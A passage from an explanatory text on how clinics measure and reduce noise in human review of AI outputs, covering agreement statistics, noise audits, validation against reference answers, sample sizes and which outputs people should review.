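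People also contradict themselves. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asked surgeons about the same 19 cases on two occasions. In 12 of the 19 cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. The review also cites work on doctors reading heart recordings in urgent cases, which identifies stress, time pressure and fatigue as sources of noise.

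### Separating ability from strictness

Level noise among people who check AI labels can arise because some are better at spotting errors or because some intervene on weaker evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory for analysing oversight, and it can separate these two causes. The sensitivity d′ introduced earlier measures ability. A second quantity, the criterion c, measures how much evidence a reviewer wants before she overturns a label:

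**c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(s) + Φ⁻¹(f)]**

A reviewer who is lenient with the model has a high c, and a strict one has a low c. The table compares two cardiologists who each review 2,000 recordings, 200 of them wrongly labelled.

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate s | 60% | 85.5% |
| False alarm rate f | 5% | 20% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Criterion c | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| Errors caught | 120 | 171 |
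| Correct labels overturned | 90 | 360 |
| Wrong labels after review | 170 | 389 |

The two reviewers are equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones, although the strict reviewer seems more skilled to a manager who looks only at catch rates and less skilled to one who counts the remaining errors. Even if both reviewers perceived the same evidence in every trace, they would disagree about 321 of the 2,000 recordings, or 16%, because the strict reviewer would overturn every label her colleague did and 321 more. To remove that disagreement, they need a common threshold rather than better training in reading traces.

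The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When the model is wrong 10% of the time and a missed error does as much harm as a needless change, the best threshold is the nine-to-one ratio worked out earlier, and the lenient reviewer does better. The general rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* multiplies that ratio by n/m, the harm of a needless change divided by the harm of a missed error. If a missed error does ten times as much harm, the ratio falls to 0.9. The strict reviewer then does better, because 29 missed errors and 360 needless changes do 650 units of harm, while the lenient reviewer's 80 missed errors and 90 needless changes do 890.

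Some disagreement reflects differences in skill. *The logic of medical reasoning* cites evidence that such differences explain part of the variation in radiologists' pneumonia diagnoses. A clinic needs reference answers to separate skill from other causes of disagreement. If a reviewer catches all 10 errors in a small sample, the 100% catch rate makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the number caught and one to the number of errors, giving 10.5/11, or about 95%. Ten errors are still too few for a reliable estimate, so the clinic should pool several batches.

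Software design can shift all reviewers' thresholds at once. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence. Their criterion was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with an added explanation. People who explored without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given a bare recommendation.

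People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion, the threshold for accepting a theme. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so applying this to cardiologists is a guess. The lower threshold was not necessarily worse, since people working alone had been very reluctant to accept a theme. An average accuracy score would have hidden the shift in threshold, a fact that matters for a clinic.

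### Measuring agreement

Without reference answers, a clinic can still measure how often its reviewers agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 AI outputs:

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Anna rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 outputs, or 85%. But both accept most outputs, so they would often agree even if they decided without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)*, p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance:

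**κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)**

By chance, Anna and Ben would both accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of outputs and both reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, so p_e is about 78.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. This means they achieve less than a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. If Anna and Ben both accepted 45 outputs, both rejected 40 and split 8 and 7 on the rest, they would still agree 85% of the time, but kappa would be 0.70. This matters when people check a good model, because nearly every output is correct, so chance agreement is very high. In *From Judgments to Issues (2026)*, two raters of AI-extracted legal reasoning gave identical scores for one quality in 78.6% of cases, yet kappa was −0.11. *Move Fast and Mend Things (2026)* reports kappas of zero for sets in which one annotator gave every output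 the same rating. If Anna accepts everything, kappa must be zero, even when Ben accepts 99 outputs out of 100.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, favour an alternative called Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided answers. For Anna and Ben's table, AC1 is 0.81. The same judgements show "minimal" agreement by kappa, on the scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, and strong agreement by AC1. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows whether the reviewers reject the same outputs, which is the clinic's most practical question. Ben rejected only 5 of the 12 outputs that Anna rejected. A clinic should keep the whole table and report this overlap beside any coefficient.

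The choice of coefficient depends on the kind of answer and the number of reviewers:

| Measure | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any categories, as a first description | Ignores chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers, unordered categories | Unstable when one answer dominates |
| Fleiss' kappa | More than two reviewers, unordered categories | The same |
| Weighted kappa | Two reviewers, ordered grades, where a near miss should count for something | Depends on the weights |
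| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of reviewers, any type of scale, gaps in the data | Unstable when one answer dominates |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical marks or measurements | Low when the cases barely differ |

Krippendorff's alpha equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For Anna and Ben it is 0.32, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it can use all of the judgements even when the reviewers change from case to case, as in a clinic where each recording goes to whichever two of five cardiologists are free.

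The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the cases. Its absolute-agreement form divides the variance between cases by the sum of that variance and system noise². If the variance in quality between letters is 3.5 and system noise² is also 3.5, the ICC is 0.5. The consistency form leaves out level noise, as does an ordinary correlation, which would be perfect if Ben always marked two points lower than Anna. When a fixed pass mark decides which letters go out, that two-point gap can change the decision, so the clinic needs the absolute-agreement form.

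An ICC also falls when all the cases are similar, even if the reviewers are careful. *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk* used percentage agreement as its main measure and rejected alpha and the ICC as misleading, because almost all image ratings fell into a single category.

Verbal labels for kappa values are conventions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable, while *Medical Diagnostic Tests* calls 0.60 to 0.79 moderate. *Counting on Consensus (2026)* notes that interpretations vary between fields and recommends treating agreement as a context-dependent indicator. Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may share a bias.

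### How far experts agree about AI outputs

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with AI answers. Physicians judged whether each answer met a stated criterion, such as seeking needed context. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa would be a little under 0.4.

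Differences in physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgements and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this remainder as pattern and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no separate term for the case and the remainder therefore includes real differences between good and bad answers. The disagreement rate can be used to correct roughly for this. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a within-case variance of 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. About 60% of the variation is therefore disagreement about the same case, and differences in strictness make up about 4% of that disagreement. Replacing the harshest and most lenient physicians would change little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell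 by 0.06 percentage points.

Physicians who graded on a scale did not agree closely either. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in MedHELM, another medical evaluation. This suggests that more than half of the variation in marks came from the graders rather than the answers.

In *GDPval (2025)*, experts from 44 occupations compare an AI's finished product with one by a professional in their field and choose the better one. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, according to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They agreed more often about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. Physicians in HealthBench also disagreed mostly on borderline answers. As models improve, reviewers may therefore disagree more even if they are just as careful.

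### Four causes and their remedies

Variation is noise only when it is unwanted. Kahneman points out that nobody wants all film critics to be identical, and that a team of specialists should notice different things. An organisation that wants to give patients consistent answers has to find out why its reviewers disagree, because the remedy depends on the cause.

Some disagreements come from errors. One cardiologist overlooked an irregular beat and would change her answer as soon as a colleague pointed it out. She needs feedback and perhaps more training, or shorter sessions if her mistakes come late in the day.

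Vague criteria cause disagreement between reviewers who notice the same things. Anna and Ben may both notice three technical terms in a letter but differ on whether it is "clear enough". The clinic can replace that phrase with narrower questions, such as whether the letter explains every technical term, and give examples of letters that pass and fail. Sibony and Sunstein recommend splitting a judgement into parts in this way. The gain may be modest. In HealthBench, criteria with more evaluative wording produced more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of it.

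Missing information has a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians labelled HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the medicine was uncertain, the rate was only 13.4%, perhaps because physicians often agree on how to answer when they know the evidence is unsettled. A clinic can respond by showing reviewers the patient's age and medication, or by letting them answer "cannot tell". This will not resolve all disagreement either, since the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

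Reviewers who have the same facts and understand the question may still disagree because their values differ. Clancy and colleagues asked the judges what their sentences were meant to achieve, and a majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Where the goal affected the sentence, judges who wanted to keep the offender away from the public usually gave the longest prison terms, and those who hoped to rehabilitate him usually gave the shortest.

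Someone with the authority must then choose a policy, or accept and record the difference. The United States chose a policy for sentencing, with mandatory ranges under a 1984 law. Variation in sentences fell significantly, but it doubled after the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005, according to strategy+business. Kahneman adds that the judges were happier without the constraint. A clinic faces the same choice over how to weigh a missed disease against a needless appointment, and leaving it to each cardiologist produces the two thresholds compared above.

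Reviewers can help to separate the causes of disagreement by writing down a reason for each judgement. If two reviewers disagree, the clinic can supply the missing facts, then clarify the criterion, and check whether they still disagree. A panel can settle any remaining disagreements.

### Running a noise audit

A noise audit measures how much interchangeable reviewers differ on identical cases. It needs no reference answers, because disagreement is visible even when nobody knows the true value. The steps below follow the protocol of Kahneman and colleagues, adapted for reviewing AI outputs and extended with repeated cases.

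1. Choose one judgement that several people make interchangeably, such as accepting or overturning a heart label. Ask the managers how much disagreement they expect and how much they would tolerate, and write the answers down.
2. Have respected members of the team collect realistic cases that cover the usual range. Include plenty of borderline outputs, because easy ones push agreement up without revealing much.
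3. Give every reviewer the same cases, with the same AI label and the same information as in ordinary work. Each works alone and gives a precise answer, such as a label or a number. Kahneman and colleagues ran each audit within one day so that word would not spread, and did not tell participants that it concerned consistency.
4. Some weeks later, put a share of the cases back among new ones, in a different order and without anything that would make them recognisable. Only these repeats can expose occasion noise. HealthBench has none, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate it from stable pattern noise.
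5. Calculate agreement between reviewers and each reviewer's agreement with herself, then compare the results with the managers' expectations.
6. Look into the reasons for the disagreements, apply the remedy that fits, and repeat the audit with fresh cases.

Suppose different reviewers disagree on 15% of the traces, and each reviewer contradicts herself on 8% of the same traces when she reviews them again. If reviewers differed only through occasion noise, they would also disagree on 8%, so lasting differences between them account for the other 7 points. Much of that gap is level noise if one reviewer overturns far more labels than another, but it is stable pattern noise if they overturn equally many and choose different ones.

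The sample must be large enough to support such comparisons. With 100 traces, a 15% disagreement rate between two reviewers has a margin of error of about 7 points. Kahneman and colleagues gave each person only two to four cases, but each case took an hour or more, and dozens of people judged it. A cardiologist can read many traces in that time.

A noise audit cannot detect an error that everyone makes. If all five cardiologists accept the model's wrong label, they agree perfectly. Automation bias can therefore make an audit look better while the review gets worse. To test for this, the clinic could hide the AI label on a random half of the cases. If the cardiologists agreed with each other more often when they could see the label, that would show the label was making their answers more alike, but the clinic would need reference answers to tell whether it was also making them more accurate.

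### Why averaging helps, and when it does not

The average of k independent judgements has the same bias as a single one, but its noise² is k times smaller:

**mean squared error of the average = bias² + noise²/k**

In the example of the four cardiologists, the mean squared error of one reading was 140, with 100 from bias and 40 from noise. Averaging four independent readings reduces the noise to 10 and the total to 110, because independent errors partly cancel out. Averaging a hundred would reduce the total to 100.4, but no number of readings could bring it below 100, because they all share the same bias.

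A majority vote serves the same purpose for labels. If three reviewers each catch 60% of errors and overturn 5% of correct labels, and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote catches 65% of errors and overturns only 0.7% of correct labels. With a model that is wrong 2% of the time, one such reviewer raises the error rate to 5.7%, but a majority vote of three lowers it to 1.4%. Nearly all of this gain comes from fewer false alarms, because reviewers seldom wrongly overturn the same label. Voting does not fix a low catch rate. If each reviewer caught only 40% of errors, the majority would catch 35%.

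Real reviewers are less independent than this. A faint abnormality that one cardiologist misses is likely to escape her colleagues too. Reviewers may also have learned from the same teacher, and they see the same AI label. If all three overlook the same 40% of errors, the catch rate stays at 60%. Wahid and colleagues warn that when cancer specialists discuss a patient together, social influence may also spread one person's error to the group. They suggest that each specialist write down a recommendation before the discussion, where time allows.

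## Validating a model against human answers before release

Before the heart model labels recordings from real patients, the clinic needs evidence that its labels are good enough. To get that evidence, the clinic states the intended use, draws cases that represent it, obtains a reference answer for each case, scores the model and decides whether to use it. A computer can do the scoring, but people have to do the rest, and their choices determine what the score means.

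### Stating the use and drawing the cases

A useful statement of intended use specifies the patients, the equipment and the decision that depends on the output. A clinic might write that its model labels resting heart recordings from walk-in adults, made on the clinic's own recorder, so that a nurse can decide who sees a cardiologist the same day. This statement doesn't cover children, so a good score would not justify using the model on them. It also shows which errors matter most, in this case missed disease.

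The clinic then draws recordings at random from recent visits of that kind and withholds them from the supplier until the model is final. Boman describes commercial software that always trained on the validation set, and so scored higher on that set than on other test cases.

A random sample may contain very few examples of a rare condition, so researchers often add more. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, searched written reports for keywords to find 500 chest X-rays that were probably abnormal, and combined them with 600 that were probably normal. Such a set shows how a model handles each kind of case, but the model's overall score on it does not apply to ordinary work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) corrects for this by weighting the result for each class of case by how often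 that class occurs in use. Suppose half of the clinic's test recordings are noisy, compared with a tenth in ordinary work, and the model mislabels 12% of noisy recordings and 2% of clean ones. Its error rate is 7% on the test, but would be 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3% in ordinary work.

### Making the reference answers

The cheapest way to get reference answers is to ask one expert. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets for testing AI that reads eye images. One grader labelled 17% of them, two graders labelled 26%, and three or more labelled 25%. For the remaining third, the number was not stated. A single grader's errors go into the reference answers, and nobody can tell how many there are.

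A majority vote removes some of them. Duggan and colleagues tested how much it helps by sending each X-ray to two separate panels of three radiologists and comparing the panels' answers. The panel members then discussed their disagreements in anonymous written comments, and the researchers compared the panels again. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Finding | Single radiologists | Majority votes | Present if anyone on the panel reports it | After discussion |
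|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouded area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Majority votes were more consistent than single radiologists on every finding, but they were not always the best method. Radiologists easily miss a subtle fracture but usually accept it once a colleague points it out, so discussion can spread a correct report that a vote would discard if only one radiologist made it. Discussion did not help for nodules. The study measured whether a second panel would give the same answer, not whether the answer was right.

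In blind double rating with adjudication, two experts answer separately without seeing the AI's output, and a third settles their differences. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* is a recent example, in which two gum specialists disagreed on how to classify 12 cases. They settled 5 by discussion and passed the other 7 to a third specialist. For data-protection reasons, the third specialist decided these hardest cases from written summaries alone, while the first two had the full charts and X-rays.

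Validation also needs a rule for questions that the experts cannot answer. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, a senior haematologist checked every answer that only one of two annotators had given, and the researchers dropped questions on which both had abstained. Dropping those questions is reasonable, but it can make the test easier than real clinical work, so a clinic that does the same should report how many it dropped.

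Some of the eye studies adjudicated only the cases where the AI and a single grader disagreed. Suppose the heart model and one cardiologist disagree on 100 of 1,000 recordings, and an adjudicator sides with the model on 40. The model's score rises from 90% to 94%. Nobody rechecks the 900 recordings they agreed on, so any errors they share still count as correct, and adjudication can raise the score but not lower it.

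A majority vote also gives every rater the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability from the answers themselves. It can start from the majority answers and count how often each rater departs from them. From those counts it works out how probable each answer is for each case, then recounts, and repeats until the results settle. Suppose a fifth of recordings are abnormal. The method estimates that one cardiologist recognises 95% of abnormal recordings and calls 2% of normal ones abnormal, while for each of two colleagues the figures are 70% and 20%. If she calls a trace abnormal and both colleagues call it normal, the odds that it is abnormal are:

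**(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.95 / 0.02) × (0.30 / 0.80)² ≈ 1.67**

That is a probability of about 63%, although a majority vote would have recorded "normal". The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If the two colleagues learned the same wrong rule, they will often agree, and the method may rate them as reliable and their more accurate colleague as unreliable.

Later events can provide reference answers that do not depend on reading the same trace or image. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists tissue samples, follow-up examinations, other kinds of scan and clinical outcomes such as survival. These add evidence that neither the model nor the raters had, so they can reveal an error that both made. But doctors mostly biopsy patients they already suspect of having the disease, so a test set of biopsied patients leaves out cases that nobody suspected. Treatment may also prevent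 an outcome that the model correctly predicted. Someone must still interpret a biopsy, and Boman cites work showing that pathologists disagree about diagnoses too.

### When the reference answers are wrong

Suppose the panel's reference answers are 95% correct, the heart model is 98% correct, and their mistakes are independent. With only two possible labels, the model matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong:

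**0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%**

The supplier's contract requires a 95% match, so the model fails even though it is more accurate than the panel that made the reference answers. A perfect model would score 95%, while a model that learned to repeat all of the panel's mistakes would score 100% with a true accuracy of 95%.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can choose the right dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. It scored the same answers from each system against three successive sets of reference answers. GPT-5.5 scored 85.4%, then 91.8%, then 95.6%. SANDWiCH, a system built for this task, scored 86.6%, 86.1% and 85.2%. SANDWiCH was therefore slightly ahead on the oldest reference answers and more than 10 points behind on the newest.

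The newest set has its own bias, because models chose which labels people reviewed. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered all 4,917 items, and the researchers sent lexicographers the 363 on which at least six variants disputed the existing label. Three lexicographers judged each item separately, without being told which sense was the existing label or a model's choice, and a label changed only if two of them agreed on another sense. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. Nobody re-examined the other 4,554 items, so the share of changed labels among the flagged items is not the error rate of the whole set. Philippov and colleagues also acknowledge that every correction moved a label towards a sense that some leading model preferred. As a check, they scored Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the selection. It gained 3.3 points from the last round of corrections, compared with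 3.8 for GPT-5.5. The corrections therefore do not favour only the model that chose the items, but they may still favour mistakes that language models share.

Reference answers are most likely to be wrong in the cases a model seems to get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used a human relabelling of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and found that 11.1% of its original labels were wrong. Of the images that all 66 classifiers appeared to get wrong, 61% were mislabelled. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognised, as images in a test of hard cases should. A clinic that investigates its model's apparent errors should therefore expect to find some errors by the panel. It should also re-examine a random sample of the cases where the model and panel agreed, because otherwise it will find only corrections that help the model.

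Wrong labels do not always change models' scores or rankings much. In ImageNet-Hard, a test built from images that an earlier model failed, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo scored models on those images against corrected answers, the best model's accuracy changed by 1 point and no top-ten model moved more than two places.

Errors that fall mainly on one group of patients are harder to notice. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart disease in women, a model that detects the missed cases will appear to raise false alarms, and a model that repeats their omissions will appear accurate. *TRIAGE* recommends documenting how the labels were produced and repeating the analysis under different assumptions about them.

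### How many cases the claim needs

Even with perfect reference answers, a small sample supports only a weak claim. If the model's error rate is e, the chance that it labels n random cases without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact result:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

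The approximation is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons reporting complication rates of zero use it for samples of more than 30.

| Random cases, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

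Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If one prompt in a thousand succeeds, a test of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding no failures.

Most models make some errors in testing, and the pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose the clinic wants to be 95% confident that the heart model mislabels fewer than 5% of recordings, and tests it on 300. The model can then make at most 8 errors, a score of at least 97.3%. A model with a true accuracy of 97% would fail this test slightly more than half the time, so a clinic that wants to accept such a model needs more recordings. The calculation also assumes that the recordings are independent, but 300 recordings from 30 patients provide less evidence than 300 from 300 different patients.

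The same limits apply to each group that matters. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* reports 99.6% accuracy for the "red" category of mouth lesion, but nearly all the images in that calculation showed no lesion, and only 14 showed a red one. The system detected 10 of those 14, or 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 88%. A clinic that most fears missing disease must plan the test around the number of diseased patients, not the total number of patients.

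The clinic should set its pass marks, including one for missed disease, before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose a mark that the model has already reached. If the model does well on clean recordings and badly on noisy ones, the clinic can release it for clean recordings only. The decision covers only this version of the model and the clinic's current patients, so the clinic should check again if either changes.

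### Reference answers for clinical trial protocols

These problems combine in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), in which Babaeipour, Charest and Wright tested their company's system for extracting facts from clinical trial protocols. A protocol sets out how a trial will run, and the facts include the registration number, the doses and the definition of an adverse event. The researchers needed reference answers for 23 protocols and considered a fully manual process too laborious. One expert extracted the facts by hand, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 each produced another version. GPT-5 then received the protocol and the three versions in random order, without being told who or what had produced each one. For each item, it chose one of the answers or wrote its own, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.

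Two human experts divided the 40 items with the lowest confidence between them, checked the results, and confirmed 35. Both also reviewed 24 items drawn at random from the rest and confirmed all 24.

The evidence is too weak to support Babaeipour and colleagues' estimate that these reference answers are about as accurate as fully manual double-blind annotation. The experts confirmed all 24 items they checked, but the error rate among the remaining items could still be as high as 11.7%, and the study includes no double-blind annotation for comparison. To show an error rate below 1%, the experts would have had to confirm 299 random items without finding a mistake.

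It may seem natural to pool the two samples and report 59 confirmations out of 64, an error rate of 7.8%. But the 40 items were the ones most likely to be wrong. The study lists 40 kinds of fact for each protocol, which makes about 920 items if GPT-5 adjudicated them all. The low-confidence items would then be about 4% of the total but 63% of the pooled sample. The two groups have to be counted separately:

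| Group | Items | Checked | Errors found | Errors the group could contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 40 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| All others | about 880 | 24 | 0 | 0 to about 103 |

On these figures, the best estimate is 5 errors in 920, or 0.5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 12%. The pooled figure of 7.8% is far too high an estimate, and it obscures the main weakness, which is that a sample of only 24 items represents 880.

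These bounds assume that the experts would have noticed any error. Babaeipour and colleagues do not state whether the experts saw GPT-5's answer before working out their own. If they did, and together noticed only 60% of wrong answers, 24 confirmations would show only that the rate of *noticed* errors is below 11.7%. The true error rate could then be as high as 11.7% / 0.6, or about 19.6%.

Seeing a model's suggestions can strongly influence the human labels used as reference answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community conversations, with five people per quotation. When people worked alone, their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap was 81% to 87%. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both wrong and missing labels, was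 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. With the suggestions, the number of quotations labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, and the labelling was no faster.

The labellers were not specialists, and the themes were open to interpretation. An expert looking up a registration number in a protocol has less reason to follow a suggestion, so the effect there is probably smaller. It would still be safer for the experts to extract the 24 random facts themselves before seeing GPT-5's version. This would take longer, but the claim about the other 880 items depends on that sample.

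Uncertainty in the reference answers matters less for the study's main comparison. The company's system scored 87.8%, while GPT-4o, working from the whole protocol, scored 62.6%, and an error rate of a few per cent could not easily produce that gap. But the system had scored only 69.6% with older models, so most of its lead came from newer models and later refinements rather than its basic design.

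### Checks that need no opinion

A program can check some parts of an output without an expert. A trial's registration number consists of the letters NCT and eight digits. In a separate experiment by Babaeipour and colleagues, someone working without AI help entered a number with only seven digits, which a format test would have rejected. A correctly formatted number can still belong to a different trial, so the program also needs to look it up in the registry. Someone else in the experiment entered the drug name "TPI 28" instead of "TPI 287". Searching the protocol for the name would have missed this error, because "TPI 287" contains "TPI 28".

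The clinic can test the heart model's software in the same way. It can check that the same recording always gets the same label, that the label arrives within two seconds, and that the software rejects a recording with a disconnected electrode. These tests verify stated requirements, and anyone can repeat them. They cannot show that a label is medically right, because nobody has defined a diseased heart as an exact condition on the voltages.

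Reviewers can require a system that extracts facts to show the passage behind each answer. A program can confirm that the passage exists, but a person usually has to judge whether it supports the answer. When GPT-4o had to find one protocol's definition of an adverse event, it returned a sentence on how to classify bleeding, which would be the wrong answer even if the sentence appeared in the protocol.

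The opposite fault is an answer that is true but has no support in the document. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines language models that label texts about named people. The models fill in what the text leaves open with what they learned in training. Accuracy scores do not reveal this, because the labels match outside databases and the answers of people who were free to use their own knowledge. The study recommends allowing "cannot determine" as an answer and running a sample of texts both with and without the names. If the label changes when the name is removed, the model was probably relying on the name.

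A formal proof can cover every input of a given kind, including inputs no one has tested. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof with sampling. In its example, a safety monitor receives whole numbers, 99.43% of which are below 50. After a small first sample of test runs, a solver (a program that decides logical questions) proves that the monitor works correctly for every number below 50. For numbers of 50 or more, the fault depends on a condition the solver cannot resolve, so the paper's tool runs the monitor on random inputs from that range. If it sampled from all inputs, only about one run in 176 would fall there.

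The proof depends on a definition of "correctly" that someone had to choose, and the 99.43% depends on the assumption that inputs average 10. If the average in real use were 20, with the same kind of distribution, about 8% of inputs would be 50 or more. The proof would still hold below 50, but the share of inputs it doesn't cover would be 14 times as large. The clinic can find out which of the two figures applies only from records of real use.

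## Choosing which outputs a person sees

After validation, the clinic knows roughly how often the heart model is wrong, but not which of its labels are wrong. Suppose the model labels 10,000 recordings a year and the cardiologists have time to read 1,000 of them. The clinic has five options, and it can combine them:

- Review everything, which means hiring more cardiologists or reading each trace faster.
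- Review by stakes. The clinic decides in advance where an error would do the most harm, for example in "normal" labels for patients with chest pain, and a person reads all of those.
- Review below a confidence threshold. The model attaches a score to each label, and people read the labels that score under a cut-off.
- Review a random sample.
- Learn a rule that hands each case to whoever is likelier to be right, the model or the person. Researchers call this learning to defer.

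### What 1,000 readings can achieve

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and the cardiologists catch 70% of the errors they see. If the tenth of recordings with the lowest confidence scores contains 60% of the errors, they will see 240 errors and catch 168 by reading that tenth. If they read a random tenth instead, they will see about 40 errors and catch about 28.

The cardiologists also overturn some correct labels. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the options compare like this:

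| What they read | Wrong labels among those read | Errors fixed | Errors added | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident 1,000 | 240 | 168 | 38 | 270 |
| Random 1,000 | 40 | 28 | 48 | 420 |
| All 10,000 | 400 | 280 | 480 | 600 |

These reviewers correct as many errors as they introduce when 6.7% of the outputs they read are wrong. Having them read the low-confidence batch, which is 24% wrong, therefore reduces errors, but having them read the whole set, which is 4% wrong, would add errors even if the cardiologists' time cost nothing.

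Accounting for the harm of each kind of error can change the order in which outputs should be reviewed. With the earlier weights of ten units of harm for missed heart disease and one for a needless appointment, a "normal" label with a 3% chance of being wrong has an expected harm of 0.3 units. An "abnormal" label with a 20% chance of being wrong has an expected harm of only 0.2 units, so it comes later in the order even though the model is much less confident in it.

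The 9,000 unread recordings in the low-confidence scheme still hold 160 errors, or 1.8%. The cardiologists could read their own batch perfectly and still miss these errors, which only a random sample of the unread recordings would reveal. Suppose two cardiologists label 300 of those recordings without seeing the model's answers, resolve their disagreements, and find 5 errors. The error rate among the unread recordings is then probably between 0.5% and 3.9%, or about 50 to 350 errors. This range narrowly excludes the 4% that the clinic would expect if the confidence scores were uninformative.

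This sample is meant to measure errors, and the 28 corrections in the table are a poor reason to draw one. A second reader should confirm each correction from the audit before anyone changes the label, because at such a low error rate a single reader adds more errors than she removes.

### Handing a case to whoever is likelier to be right

A confidence threshold is based only on the model's chance of being right, but a trace that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the cardiologist. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel presented in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag developed in 2020, compares the model's chance of being right with the cardiologist's.

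For a case x, let a(x) be the chance that the model's answer is right and h(x) the chance that the person's answer is right. Let c be the cost of her time, as a fraction of the cost of one error. The case goes to the person when:

**h(x) − a(x) > c**

If she has time for only 1,000 cases, she takes those with the largest differences, and stops early if the difference falls below c.

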